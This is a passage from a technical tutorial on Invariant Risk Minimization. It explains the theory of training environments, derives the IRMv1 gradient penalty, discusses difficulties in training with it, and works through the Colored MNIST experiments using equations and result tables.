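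The three-variable problem does. For x = (−1, 0), the vector in each environment is (−s, −2s), so all the vectors lie on one line, however many values of s we include. This corresponds to the feature 2·X1 − X2, which has zero correlation with Y at every s, so the best linear classifier on it always predicts 0.

Two environments are nevertheless enough to find the right rule in this problem. If a1·X1 + a2·X2 is invariant, multiplying it by a single number cannot lower its risk in either environment. Setting the corresponding derivative to zero gives

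s·(a1² + 2·a1·a2 + 2·a2² − a1 − 2·a2) + a2² = 0

This can hold at both s = 10 and s = 20 only if a2 = 0, and then a1 must be 0 or 1. The rule with a1 = 1 has the lower risk, so IRM selects it. So general position is sufficient but not necessary, and Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic.

### The synthetic experiment

Arjovsky and colleagues also tested a larger version of the three-variable problem, with ten causes and ten effects of Y as inputs. They trained on 1,000 samples from three environments, with noise scales of 0.2, 2 and 5. The theorem requires 13 environments at rank 10, far more than they used.

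The experiments covered eight setups, one for each combination of three two-way choices. The model received either the original variables or a scrambled mixture of them. A hidden variable that influenced Y, its causes and its effects was either present or absent. The environment changed the noise either in Y or in its effects. The hidden variable makes the noise in Y depend on the causes of Y, which violates an assumption of Theorem 9, so the four setups that include it fall outside the theorem for this reason too.

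They trained IRM in its practical form, IRMv1, and used the environment with noise scale 5 to choose the penalty weight. They then measured the error in the estimated coefficients on the causes and how much weight remained on the effects. IRM was the most accurate method on both measures in all eight setups, and its errors were usually orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. Invariant causal prediction, the method of Peters and colleagues, rejected most of the variables as direct causes, so it gave little weight to the effects but had large errors in the coefficients on the true causes.

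The experiment is good evidence that three environments can be enough for linear problems of this kind, even when the theorem does not apply. It provides little evidence about images, where the relation between the inputs and the hidden variables is nonlinear.

### Beyond linear models

Arjovsky and colleagues tried to extend the theorem to nonlinear representations but could not formulate a suitable version of general position. Kamath and colleagues instead let a parameter θ determine the environment, so the question becomes how smoothly the data distribution has to change with θ.

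If the data distribution is only continuous in the environment parameter θ, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough. Kamath and colleagues' Proposition 7 gives an example with two-bit environments. As θ rises from 0 to 1/4, the error rate of X1 stays at 10% while that of X2 rises from 0 to 30%. Above 1/4, the error rate of X2 stays at 30% while that of X1 rises from 10% toward 100%. Someone who trains on every environment below 1/4 will correctly find that X1 is invariant across them, but has no way to know that its error rate will rise above 1/4.

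Their Proposition 8 rules out such turns by requiring every probability to be an analytic function of θ, meaning that a power series describes it near each point. An analytic function that is constant on a small interval is constant everywhere. If there are also only finitely many possible inputs and labels, almost any two environments determine which predictors are invariant across the whole family. This is because, for any group of inputs whose average label varies with θ, the pairs of environments in which the two averages agree have measure zero. There are finitely many groups, so the exceptional pairs together also have measure zero.

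With infinitely many possible inputs, the proof needs a set of training environments with positive measure, such as an interval of θ. Kamath and colleagues do not know whether a finite number of environments could be enough. The result for scalar IRM, which restricts the classifier to multiplication by one number, needs such a set even when the number of possible inputs is finite.

"Almost any two" also assumes perfect knowledge of each distribution. Suppose X2 disagrees with the label 10% of the time in one environment and 10.1% in the other. When X2 is 1, the average labels are 0.8 and 0.798. Reducing the standard error to the size of that difference, 0.002, would take about 180,000 such examples from each environment. Patel's guarantee for finite samples therefore requires every non-invariant set to differ from invariance by a minimum margin. The choice of statistical test also matters,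 because two natural designs that Patel tried wrongly rejected invariance 49% and 100% of the time, when the intended rate was 5%.

*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) proves a guarantee for nonlinear models under assumptions about the hidden variables behind the data. These variables must produce the observed input in the same way in every environment, with no unobserved common causes. Given the label and the environment, their distribution must belong to an exponential family, a broad class that includes the Gaussian. The paper's method, iCaRL, first recovers the hidden variables up to simple transformations, then identifies the direct causes of Y among them and trains a classifier on those. This replaces the two-level problem with two separate ones, but the guarantee no longer applies if the assumptions are wrong.

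## From the constraint to the gradient penalty

IRMv1 computes one derivative per environment, whereas exact IRM repeatedly searches for the best classifier. Arjovsky and colleagues derived IRMv1 in several steps, most of which fix a fault in a more obvious penalty.

They begin by moving the constraint into the objective:

minimize Σ [ R^e(w∘Φ) + λ·D(w, Φ, e) ] over Φ and w

The penalty D(w, Φ, e) measures how far w is from being an optimal classifier on Φ in environment e, and it is zero when w is optimal. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the risk, so λ = 0 gives ERM. D must be differentiable in both w and Φ to use gradient descent.

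The derivation starts with squared loss and a linear classifier. Φ can still be any function, but w is now a list of coefficients, one for each feature, and the prediction is wᵀΦ(X).

### Distance to the best classifier

Under squared loss, the best coefficients in an environment have an explicit formula, provided the matrix in it is invertible:

w^e = E[Φ Φᵀ]⁻¹ · E[Φ·Y]

(Φ is short for Φ(X) here.) The obvious penalty is the squared distance between w and these coefficients:

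D_dist = ‖w − w^e‖²

To see what goes wrong in the three-variable problem, let the features be X1 and c·X2, and let the classifier be w = (1, 0). The prediction is then X1 for every c, so the risk does not depend on c, and only the penalty can determine c. The correct value is c = 0, because with any other c a different classifier could use X2 to lower the risk.

The regression on X1 and X2 has coefficients 1/(s + 1) and s/(s + 1). Multiplying X2 by c divides its coefficient by c, so the squared distance from (1, 0) is

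D_dist = (s/(s + 1))² · (1 + 1/c²)

| c | Distance penalty, s = 10 | Normal-equation penalty (explained below), s = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 8,265 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 83.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 10,000 |

At c = 0 the second feature is always zero, so its coefficient has no effect and (1, 0) is one of the best classifiers. When c is close to but not exactly 0, the distance is very large, because least squares compensates for the tiny feature with a huge coefficient. A method that adjusts c in small steps would therefore move away from the right answer, c = 0.

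The 2019 paper adds that the distance approaches zero as c grows, but only the 1/c² term in the formula vanishes. The distance instead approaches (s/(s + 1))², which is 0.83 at s = 10 and 0.91 at s = 20. This limit is above zero because the best coefficient on X1 is 1/(s + 1) rather than 1 when X2 is also available. The practical objection still holds, since the distance keeps falling as c moves away from 0.

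The paper also reports that strongly regularizing the least-squares fit does not fix the problem. For example, ridge regression adds a multiple of the squared coefficients to the error, which stops them from growing without limit. With a multiple of 1 and s = 10, the distance is 0.008 at c = 0, rises to 2.77 near c = 0.32, and then falls toward 0.85. Gradient descent from c = 1 would therefore still move in the wrong direction, away from c = 0.

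### Violation of the normal equations

The trouble comes from the matrix inverse. Multiplying both sides of the formula by E[Φ Φᵀ] removes it and gives the normal equations, E[Φ Φᵀ]·w^e = E[Φ·Y]. The next candidate penalty measures how badly w violates them:

D_lin = ‖E[Φ Φᵀ]·w − E[Φ·Y]‖²

In the example, the violation is s − s = 0 for the first feature and c·s − 2·c·s = −c·s for the second. The penalty is therefore c²s², which is smooth and has its only minimum at c = 0. In general, D_lin is zero exactly when w is optimal among linear classifiers, because the squared error is convex in w. But D_lin is not convex in Φ.

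D_lin depends on how the features are scaled. Multiplying the features by a number γ and dividing the classifier by γ leaves every prediction unchanged but multiplies D_lin by γ². For example, ERM on the pooled data gives coefficients of 1/16 on X1 and 15/16 on X2. If the features are X1 and X2 themselves, D_lin is (5/16)², or about 0.098, in each environment. Dividing the features by 100 and multiplying the classifier by 100 reduces it to about 0.00001. Training could therefore shrink the penalty almost to zero without reducing the model's reliance on X2.

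The loophole exists because many pairs of Φ and w give the same predictor. For any invertible map Ψ,

w∘Φ = (w∘Ψ⁻¹)∘(Ψ∘Φ)

A suitable Ψ can turn a nonzero w into any other nonzero vector while changing the representation so that the predictions stay the same. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore fix w in advance and train only Φ. With w fixed, shrinking the features also shrinks the predictions, which generally affects the risk, although feature scale can still influence the size of the penalty. As λ goes to infinity, the solutions approach those of the two-level problem with linear classifiers.

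### Why one number is enough

If any nonzero vector will do, we can choose w = (1, 0, …, 0), which makes the first feature the whole prediction. The other features still affect the penalty, since each one's average product with the prediction error must be zero. But Φ can meet these requirements without changing the prediction by setting the other features to zero, as c = 0 did in the example. This suggests using a single feature and w = 1.

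Theorem 4 of the 2019 paper confirms that this loses nothing when the predictor is linear. Write the prediction as vᵀX, where v lists the coefficients of the whole predictor, and let Φ be a matrix, so that v = Φᵀw. Suppose the risk R^e(v) is convex and differentiable in every environment. Then v can be split into a Φ and a w that is optimal on Φ in every environment if and only if

v · ∇R^e(v) = 0 for every environment e

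The gradient ∇R^e(v) lists how fast the risk changes with each coefficient. The condition means that scaling the whole predictor slightly up or down does not change the risk to first order. It can hold even when the gradient is nonzero, as long as the gradient is perpendicular to v. In the three-variable problem, the gradient at v = (1, 0) is (0, −2s), which is perpendicular to v, so the condition holds even though putting weight on X2 would lower the risk in both environments.

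For one direction of the proof, suppose w is optimal on Φ. Then the derivative of the risk with respect to w is zero, so Φ·∇R^e(v) = 0. Multiplying by wᵀ gives wᵀΦ·∇R^e(v) = v·∇R^e(v) = 0.

For the converse, suppose v is perpendicular to the gradient in every environment. Let Φ be any matrix that maps all these gradients to zero and whose nullspace (the vectors it maps to zero) is perpendicular to v. The vectors of the form Φᵀw are exactly those perpendicular to the nullspace, so v = Φᵀw for some w. The derivative of the risk with respect to w is Φ·∇R^e(v), which is zero because Φ maps every gradient to zero. Since the risk is convex, w is optimal in every environment.

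The simplest choice is a Φ whose only row is v, with w = 1. Other choices keep more features. For example, if the inputs are ten causes and ten effects of Y, and there is no hidden variable, the gradients at the causal rule involve only the effects, so a matrix that keeps all ten causes also works. Keeping more features can help because Theorem 9, which extends invariance from the training environments to all others, often needs fewer environments when the representation has higher rank. One can search with a single feature and still apply the theorem to a higher-rank representation of the same predictor.

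### Ellipses with separate meeting points

For squared loss, the condition in one environment is

vᵀ E[X Xᵀ] v = vᵀ E[X·Y]

If E[X Xᵀ] is invertible, the solutions form an ellipsoid, or an ellipse when there are two inputs. The zero predictor and the environment's own least-squares solution lie at opposite points on it. A linear predictor satisfies the condition in every environment if it lies on all of their ellipsoids.

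This condition left only two candidates in the three-variable problem, because the ellipses for s = 10 and s = 20 share only the points (0, 0), the zero predictor, and (1, 0), the invariant rule. The invariant rule has the lower risk, but the two solutions are isolated from each other. The rule 0.5·X1 lies halfway between them. There, the derivative of the risk with respect to the scale of the predictor is −5 in one environment and −10 in the other, so the sum of the squared derivatives is 125, compared with 0 at both solutions. The solution set is therefore not convex, and the result of training can depend on the starting point.

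Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, show this dependence in a similar problem. The task is to predict an angle from two others, all coded as points on a circle. The first input equals the target 75% of the time in both environments, while the second equals it 100% of the time in one and 80% in the other. When an input does not equal the target, it is random. Here the two ellipses cross at four points:

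- (0, 0), the zero predictor
- (0.75, 0), the invariant rule
- (0.667, 0.236), which has a lower training loss than the invariant rule
- (0.667, −0.236)

The last two are not invariant, but they still satisfy the scalar condition. Huh and Baidya ran gradient descent from several starting points with a penalty weight of 50,000, and most runs did not reach the invariant rule.

### From least squares to any convex loss

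With a single feature f = Φ(X) and w = 1, the normal-equation penalty reduces to (E[f²] − E[f·Y])². The derivative of the squared error E[(Y − w·f)²] with respect to w, taken at w = 1, is 2·(E[f²] − E[f·Y]). The penalty is therefore a quarter of the squared derivative, and λ can absorb the factor of four. Writing it as a derivative removes the reference to least squares and gives the final objective, IRMv1:

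minimize Σ [ R^e(Φ) + λ·‖∇_w R^e(w·Φ)‖² ] over Φ, with the gradient taken at w = 1.0

Φ is now the entire predictor. The number w = 1.0 is a dummy classifier that stays fixed during training and is used only to take the gradient. If Φ has several outputs, such as one score per class, w multiplies all of them.

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) explains why a zero derivative is the right test. For squared and cross-entropy loss, the risk of w·Φ is convex in w, so its derivative at w = 1 is zero exactly when no other value of w gives a lower risk. Without convexity, the derivative could also be zero at a maximum.

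In binary classification, f is the logit, the number that a sigmoid function turns into a probability p. With labels 0 and 1 and cross-entropy loss, the derivative is

E[(p − Y)·f]

This derivative shows whether the predictions are overconfident or underconfident. In the two-bit example, X2 matches the label 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. A predictor that assigns probability 0.85 to the label matching X2 is underconfident in the first environment, where the derivative is −0.087, and overconfident in the second, where it is 0.087. A predictor that assigns probability 0.75 to the label matching X1 has a derivative of zero in both environments, because X1 matches the label 75% of the time in each.

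The penalty takes its simplest form for a single input X with coefficient β. If the loss is half the squared error, the derivative is −c·β + q·β², where c = E[X·Y] and q = E[X²]. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) expands its square into an exact polynomial:

c²β² − 2cqβ³ + q²β⁴

The penalty is zero at β = 0 and at β = c/q, the environment's least-squares coefficient. If that coefficient differs between environments, only β = 0 makes the penalty zero in all of them, so a large λ pushes the coefficient of an unstable input toward zero.

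The paper also considers the case where β is the product of two weights, as in a two-layer linear network. The three terms are then of fourth, sixth and eighth order in the weights, while the risk changes at second order. The risk therefore dominates early training when the weights start small.

### How large λ has to be

In the three-variable problem, the pooled rule (1/16, 15/16) has risks of 0.918 and 0.957, or 1.875 in total. The derivatives of these risks at w = 1 are 0.586 for s = 10 and −0.586 for s = 20. They cancel when added, which is why ERM can return this rule. The penalty squares each derivative before adding them, so it is 0.343 in each environment and 0.687 in total.

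The invariant rule has zero penalty and a total risk of 30. It beats the pooled rule only if

1.875 + 0.687·λ > 30

which requires λ to exceed about 41. The penalty on the pooled rule is small because its scale is nearly right in both environments. The best multipliers are 0.985 for s = 10 and 1.008 for s = 20, so a test that only rescales the predictor finds little to correct.

Beating the pooled rule is also a low bar, since other rules offer better compromises between risk and penalty. Minimizing the full objective over both coefficients gives the following results:

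| λ | Coefficient on X1 | Coefficient on X2 | Total risk | Total penalty before weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 | 0.938 | 1.9 | 0.687 |
| 100 | 0.740 | 0.457 | 10.4 | 0.035 |
| 10,000 | 0.977 | 0.115 | 23.8 | 0.00014 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999 | 0.026 | 28.5 | 0.0000004 |

The coefficient on X2 is roughly proportional to the inverse cube root of λ, so reducing it tenfold takes a thousandfold increase in λ. It never reaches zero at finite λ, because the penalty is flat at the invariant rule and a little weight on X2 lowers the risk. Since interventions can make X2 arbitrarily large, the out-of-distribution risk is infinite for every row of the table. In practice, a coefficient of 0.026 may do little harm if X2 stays within a moderate range.

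Progress is slow partly because, in this particular problem, the two ellipses touch at (1, 0) without crossing, so a short move from that point can stay close to both. If a1 is chosen to minimize the penalty, the total penalty is only 0.8·a2⁴, or 0.00008 when a2, the coefficient on X2, is 0.1.

Ahuja and colleagues prove a better rate under a stronger version of the general-position condition. They minimize the risk subject to a limit ε on the average penalty, and exclude predictors close to zero. Given enough environments, and a number of examples that grows as 1/ε², with high probability the solution lies within about √ε of the correct coefficients. In the three-variable problem, which violates the condition, the error can be as large as the fourth root of the penalty.

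The units of measurement also matter. If we divide X1, X2 and Y by 10, the risk of every rule falls by a factor of 100 and the penalty by a factor of 10,000. The threshold of 41 then becomes about 4,100, although the problem is the same.

This may help explain a result from Xiao and Madhyastha's *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation* (2021). They tested four larger versions of the regression problem, drawing the true weights from a Gaussian distribution with a scale of either 0.35 or 0.1. IRMv1 outperformed ERM in all four versions at 0.35 and did worse in all four at 0.1. They suggest that IRMv1 works best when the true weights are close to the dummy value of 1. Theorem 4 gives no reason for this, because Φ can have any coefficients. But smaller weights make the target smaller, which weakens the penalty relative to the risk if λ stays the same.

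Other tests on this type of problem favor IRMv1. Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021), in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, used five causes and five effects of the target as inputs and trained on 10,000 examples from each of three environments. At test time they shuffled the effects across examples, so that only the causes were informative. For comparison, they trained an oracle on data in which the effects were already shuffled. The mean squared errors were:

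| Environment | ERM | IRMv1 | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.62 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Second | 14.25 | 11.98 | 11.27 |
| Third | 24.22 | 21.27 | 19.93 |

On average, IRMv1 removed about three quarters of ERM's excess error over the oracle. It did almost as well when the researchers scrambled the inputs with a random rotation. But in a classification problem modeled on the cows and camels example, its error rates of 42% to 50% were no better than ERM's, while the oracle made no errors.

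### Open questions about nonlinear classifiers

Exact IRM allows w to be any function, whereas IRMv1 tests only multiplication by a number. Huh and Baidya compare the two by making small changes to a predictor's output o. Under squared loss, exact invariance requires that adding a small multiple of any function of o leave the risk unchanged to first order in every environment. This holds only if the average of Y equals o at every output value o. IRMv1 tests only o itself, which gives the single equation E[o·Y] = E[o²]. Errors at different output values can cancel in this equation.

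Arjovsky and colleagues knew that some predictors, such as the zero predictor when the mean of Y is not zero, pass the linear test without being invariant. They expected the risk term to rule out such cases, because if a nonlinear function of the output predicted Y better, a flexible Φ could include that function and lower the risk.

The argument has a gap, because the risk term sums the risks from all the environments. If correcting a predictor lowers the risk in one environment and raises it by the same amount in another, the total does not change. The predictor is not invariant, but minimizing the risk term does not favor the correction.

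The 2019 paper leaves three questions open:

- Are there non-invariant predictors that neither the risk term nor the penalty would rule out?
- What would one gain by testing w against a larger class of functions?
- How could one build a penalty for such a class?

Kamath and colleagues later answered the first question with simple examples in which the linear form fails to capture the invariance and can generalize worse than ERM.

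Arjovsky explains in his thesis why the same gradient penalty does not carry over directly to nonlinear classifiers. If w is a neural network, the risk is generally not convex in its weights, so a zero gradient could mark a saddle point, where w is not optimal. There can be many such points.

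## Training with the penalty

One can minimize IRMv1 by gradient descent. Each step requires second derivatives because the penalty contains a derivative, but standard software such as PyTorch computes them automatically.

### Estimating the squared gradient

Training often uses mini-batches, which are small random samples of the data. The gradient on a mini-batch equals the true gradient on average, but its square does not. Let g be the true derivative in one environment, ĝ its estimate from b examples, and v the variance of the derivative across single examples. Then

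E[ĝ²] = g² + v/b

The extra term varies between predictors, so it can change their ranking. In the three-variable problem with 100 examples from each environment, the invariant rule has a true penalty of 0, but its squared mini-batch gradients add up to 20 on average. The pooled ERM rule has a true penalty of 0.687 and an average estimate of about 2.9. The biased estimate therefore ranks the ERM rule ahead of the invariant one.

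Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this by drawing two independent mini-batches from the same environment and multiplying their gradients. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, so

E[ĝ₁·ĝ₂] = E[ĝ₁]·E[ĝ₂] = g²

A single product can be negative, but the estimate is right on average. The paper's formula pairs up the examples of the two batches and adds the products of their gradients, so the sum must be divided by b to estimate g². Averaging each batch's gradients before multiplying gives a less noisy estimate. When g is zero, its standard deviation is v/b instead of v/√b.

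### The authors' short program

The 2019 paper includes a short PyTorch program that averages before multiplying. Its data come from two independent copies of the three-variable problem, with s = 0.01 in one environment and s = 1 in the other, and 10,000 examples in each. The target is the sum of the two Y values, so the correct rule has a coefficient of 1 on both causes and 0 on both effects. Φ consists of four coefficients, all starting at 1. The program repeats these steps 50,000 times:

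1. Shuffle the examples in each environment and compute the squared error of each one, with the prediction multiplied by the dummy classifier w = 1.
2. Average the errors of the even-numbered examples and differentiate the average with respect to w. Do the same for the odd-numbered examples.
3. Multiply the two derivatives to get the penalty for that environment.
4. Add up the risks and penalties, and change Φ by a small gradient step on 0.00001 × risk + penalty.

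The weighting in the last step is equivalent to setting λ = 100,000 and dividing the whole objective by λ. With unlimited data, the minimum of this objective has coefficients of about 1 on the causes and 0.009 on the effects.

When Φ has one score f_k for each class k, all multiplied by the same w, the derivative for cross-entropy loss is

E[ Σ (p_k − y_k)·f_k ], summing over the classes

where p_k is the predicted probability of class k, and y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The penalty remains one squared number per environment regardless of the number of classes, so overconfidence about one class can cancel underconfidence about another. The released code for the synthetic regression experiment uses a stricter version, in which Φ is a square matrix, the dummy classifier is a vector of ones, and each entry of the vector has its own derivative in the penalty.

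### The schedule for λ

For Colored MNIST, where color predicts the label in training but is misleading at test time, "Invariant Risk Minimization" keeps λ at 1 for the first 50 to 250 steps, then raises it to a value between 100 and 1,000,000. One setting in the code raises λ to about 191,257 after 190 steps. Training lasts 501 steps and uses Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter.

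Each step uses the full batch of 25,000 images per environment, and the code squares the gradient computed on that batch. The resulting bias is small, but not negligible once multiplied by λ. For an ideal predictor that gives the label suggested by the digit a probability of 0.75, the bias is about 0.000009 in each environment. Multiplied by the λ of 191,257, it becomes 1.7, while the predictor's risk is 0.56.

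Ahuja and colleagues kept the switch at 190 steps in their own experiments but used batches of 512 images and 1,000 steps. They chose λ from four values between 10,000 and 100,000, using held-out data from the training environments.

When λ exceeds 1, the code divides the entire loss by λ, which keeps the gradients in a reasonable range without moving the minimum. Without the division, the gradients could become many thousands of times larger at the switch, and plain gradient descent would then take enormous steps. Adam divides its steps by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so a constant factor has little effect. A sudden jump can still disturb training until the average adjusts.

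### Collapse to a constant output

*Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent attempt to reproduce the Colored MNIST results, reports that when the penalty is too strong compared with the risk, the most common failure is that the network gives the same output for every image. Accuracy then stays at 50% in all environments. The network is in effect the zero predictor, which has zero penalty, so the gradient of the penalty does not move the network away from it.

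The risk would still fall if the output began to follow the digit, but a large penalty can prevent this. Consider a predictor with logit β when the digit suggests label 1 and −β when it suggests label 0. The digit is right 75% of the time in every environment, so the best β is log 3, or about 1.1. If σ is the sigmoid function, the derivative in the penalty is

β·(σ(β) − 0.75)

The penalty is zero at β = 0 and at β = 1.1, but not in between. With λ = 1, the total loss decreases throughout the interval from β = 0 to β = 1.1. Once λ exceeds about 16, the penalty creates a barrier in the loss between these two points. At λ = 191,257 there is a local minimum at β ≈ 0.00001, where every predicted probability is almost exactly one half. Gradient descent will not cross the barrier, which is about 780 high, to reduce the risk by 0.13.

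The warm-up lets the outputs grow before this barrier appears. The reproduction instead increased λ gradually from 0. Training accuracy exceeded 70% and test accuracy exceeded 60%, though results varied greatly with the random seed. When λ was too small, the network behaved as it does with ERM, with more than 80% training accuracy and about 10% test accuracy.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analyze the warm-up mathematically for a small convolutional network. Their data contain a stable feature, a spurious feature and noise. They prove the following:

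- With a large λ from the start, IRMv1 drives the penalty close to zero while learning almost nothing about either feature.
- ERM learns both features, and learns the spurious one faster if it predicts the label better on average.
- If IRMv1 takes over after ERM has converged, its next step strengthens the stable feature and weakens the spurious one.
- If ERM has barely learned the stable feature by then, the next step weakens that feature further.

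The last two results cover only a single step in a network with linear activations. They explain why a warm-up can help, but not how long it should last.

### Dependence on the initial features

Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, tested how much the warm-up matters on Colored MNIST. They trained nine methods, including IRMv1, after 0 to 250 epochs of ERM (an epoch is one pass through the data). Without ERM, all nine failed at all five penalty weights tested. Too much ERM could reduce test accuracy by more than 20 points, and the best amount differed between methods.

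They then pretrained a network on images without color so that it would start from the correct solution. Even with the largest penalty weight in their search, training with IRMv1 moved the network away from this solution, and test accuracy fell. They conclude that such penalties are too strong to optimize reliably and too weak to enforce their constraints. The network could also have drifted because the penalty has other solutions that use color.

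Their remedy, called Bonsai, gives the network a wide range of features before IRMv1 starts. It trains an ordinary model and splits the training examples by whether the model classifies them correctly. A new model then minimizes the larger of the two groups' average losses, so it has to find features that the earlier model missed. After one or more rounds, a single network learns to reproduce the predictions of all the models, which combines their features.

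| Starting point for IRMv1 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 54.0% |
| ERM | 68.9% |
| Bonsai | 66.5% |
| Bonsai, with the features frozen | 69.9% |

(A network trained without color reached 72.1%. The researchers chose the settings by test accuracy, which favors ERM initialization because its results depend so much on the number of epochs.)

Bonsai helped IRMv1 only when the features stayed frozen, and the gain over a well-chosen ERM warm-up was one point. Bonsai's advantage over ERM features was larger in experiments by Chen, Huang and colleagues, who froze the features in each case. IRMv1 reached 59.8% with ERM features, 70.3% with Bonsai features and 70.6% with features from their own method, FeAT. Like Bonsai, FeAT searches for new features on misclassified examples, but it keeps training on the correctly classified ones so that the network retains what it has learned. Too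 many rounds can undo this. The FeAT network itself had a test accuracy of 70.6% after two rounds but 10.1% after a third.

### Smaller batches

Most later work copied the full-batch training of the original Colored MNIST experiment. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) compared full-batch training with training on batches of 1,000 images for seven methods, measuring average accuracy over several test environments. One of the methods was IRMv0, which trains w along with Φ and penalizes the gradient with respect to all of w's parameters.

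| Method | Batch of 50,000 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 67.13% | 68.33% |
| IRMv0 | 65.39% | 68.37% |
| Average of all seven methods | 67.02% | 68.44% |

The gain for IRMv1 is small, but IRMv0, which is 1.7 points behind IRMv1 with full batches, matches it with batches of 1,000. Some of the reported differences between methods may therefore come from batch size. The researchers also tried three techniques designed to improve large-batch training, and the best raised IRMv1 to only 67.79%.

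One proposed explanation for the benefit of small batches is that their randomness helps training escape poor local minima. In plots of the loss, small-batch IRMv1 ended in a flatter region, which often goes with better generalization. Smaller batches also increase the bias from squaring a single batch's gradient, so the two-batch estimate matters more.

### Risk and penalty as competing objectives

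A fixed λ is one way to trade off risk against the penalty. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) treats the two as separate objectives whose gradients often conflict. A solution is Pareto optimal if no other solution improves one objective without making another worse.

Minimizing a weighted sum can miss some of these solutions. Suppose the only three predictors available have the following values:

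| Predictor | Risk | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 1 | 0 |

All three are Pareto optimal, but no λ makes B the minimizer. The totals are λ for A, 0.6 + 0.6·λ for B, and 1 for C. For every λ, at least one of A and C has a lower total than B.

The PAIR method adds a third objective, the variance of the risk across environments, because in some problems the IRMv1 penalty and the risk both favor the wrong predictor. It trains in two phases. The first minimizes the risk alone, like a warm-up. In the second, an algorithm reweights the objectives at every step to bring their values toward preset ratios. In most of the experiments, the target was a penalty ten billion times smaller than the risk and a variance a trillion times smaller. The user still has to set these ratios in place of a fixed λ, although the results changed little across the ratios tested.

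They tested it on Colored MNIST and on a variant in which the digit predicts the label better than color does:

| Method | Colored MNIST | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| Variance penalty alone | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Both penalties, fixed weights | 65.8% | 81.6% |
| PAIR | 69.2% | 83.7% |

Changing the weights during training improved on fixed weights by 3.4 and 2.1 points. On the variant, the variance penalty alone also gives most of the gain over IRMv1. On six datasets from WILDS, a collection of tasks with natural differences between environments, PAIR had the best average rank of nine methods, at 2.17. ERM averaged 4.50, and IRMv1 came last at 7.67.

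## Colored MNIST: what was built and what it showed

Much of the evidence on IRMv1 comes from Colored MNIST, an image task that Arjovsky and colleagues built for the 2019 paper. Like the three-variable problem, it has a stable feature and a spurious feature that predicts better in training, but here a neural network has to find both in the pixels.

### Making the dataset

Each gray MNIST image goes through four steps:

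1. Give it a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with probability 0.25 to get the final label, Y.
3. Copy Y into a color bit, and flip the bit with probability p.
4. Color the digit red if the bit is 1 and green if it is 0.

The color rate p is 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment. Each training environment has 25,000 images and the test environment has 10,000. The network receives each image reduced to 14 by 14 pixels, with one channel for red and one for green.

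The color depends on the final label, so it carries information about the random flips in step 2, which the digit's shape does not reveal. This is why color can predict the label better than shape. A classifier that recognized every digit would be right 75% of the time in every environment. A rule that uses only color is right 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, or 85% on average, but only 10% of the time at test.

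Combining the two features does not raise training accuracy above 85%. In the second training environment, the color is right and the digit wrong for 22.5% of images (0.9 × 0.25), while the digit is right and the color wrong for 7.5%. In the first, the figures are 20% and 15%. The most accurate rule in training therefore follows the color whenever the two disagree, and more data would not change this.

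### Accuracy in training and at test

Arjovsky and colleagues trained each kind of network ten times. For comparison, they also trained a network with ERM on uncolored images.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from the digit alone | 75% | 75% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |

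ERM's training accuracy of 87.4% is higher than the 85% achievable from color alone, so the network must have memorized some of the flipped labels. Its test accuracy of 17.1% is also higher than the 10% expected from color alone. Digit and color disagree on 70% of the test images, and a network that read digits perfectly would score 17.1% if it followed the digit in about one in nine of those images and the color in the rest. The same network would score about 84% on new images from the training environments. By this estimate, memorizing accounts for three or four points of ERM's training accuracy.

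IRMv1's accuracy is almost 17 points lower than ERM's in training and 50 points higher at test. It still falls by 3.9 points between training and test, compared with 0.5 for the grayscale network, which suggests that IRMv1 still uses color a little. Its test accuracy also varies more between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, compared with 0.6 for ERM.

### Comparing the outputs across environments

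Accuracy is an indirect test of invariance. A more direct test is to compare, across environments, how often the label is 1 among images that receive the same output h from the network. Because h is a single number, the logit, Arjovsky and colleagues could plot P(Y = 1 | h) as one curve per environment. The curves coincide if the predictor is invariant.

The ideal values are easy to work out because digit and color are independent given the label. The digits 5 to 9 give odds of 3 to 1 in favor of label 1. Red gives odds of 4 to 1 in the first training environment, 9 to 1 in the second and 1 to 9 at test. Multiplying the two odds gives the probability for each kind of image:

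| Image | P(Y = 1), p = 0.2 | P(Y = 1), p = 0.1 | P(Y = 1), test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 9, red | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| 0 to 4, red | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| 5 to 9, green | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| 0 to 4, green | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| 5 to 9, color ignored | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0 to 4, color ignored | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If a network gives a different output to each combination of digit and color, its curves are clearly separate even between the two training environments. A network that ignores color has the same curve in every environment.

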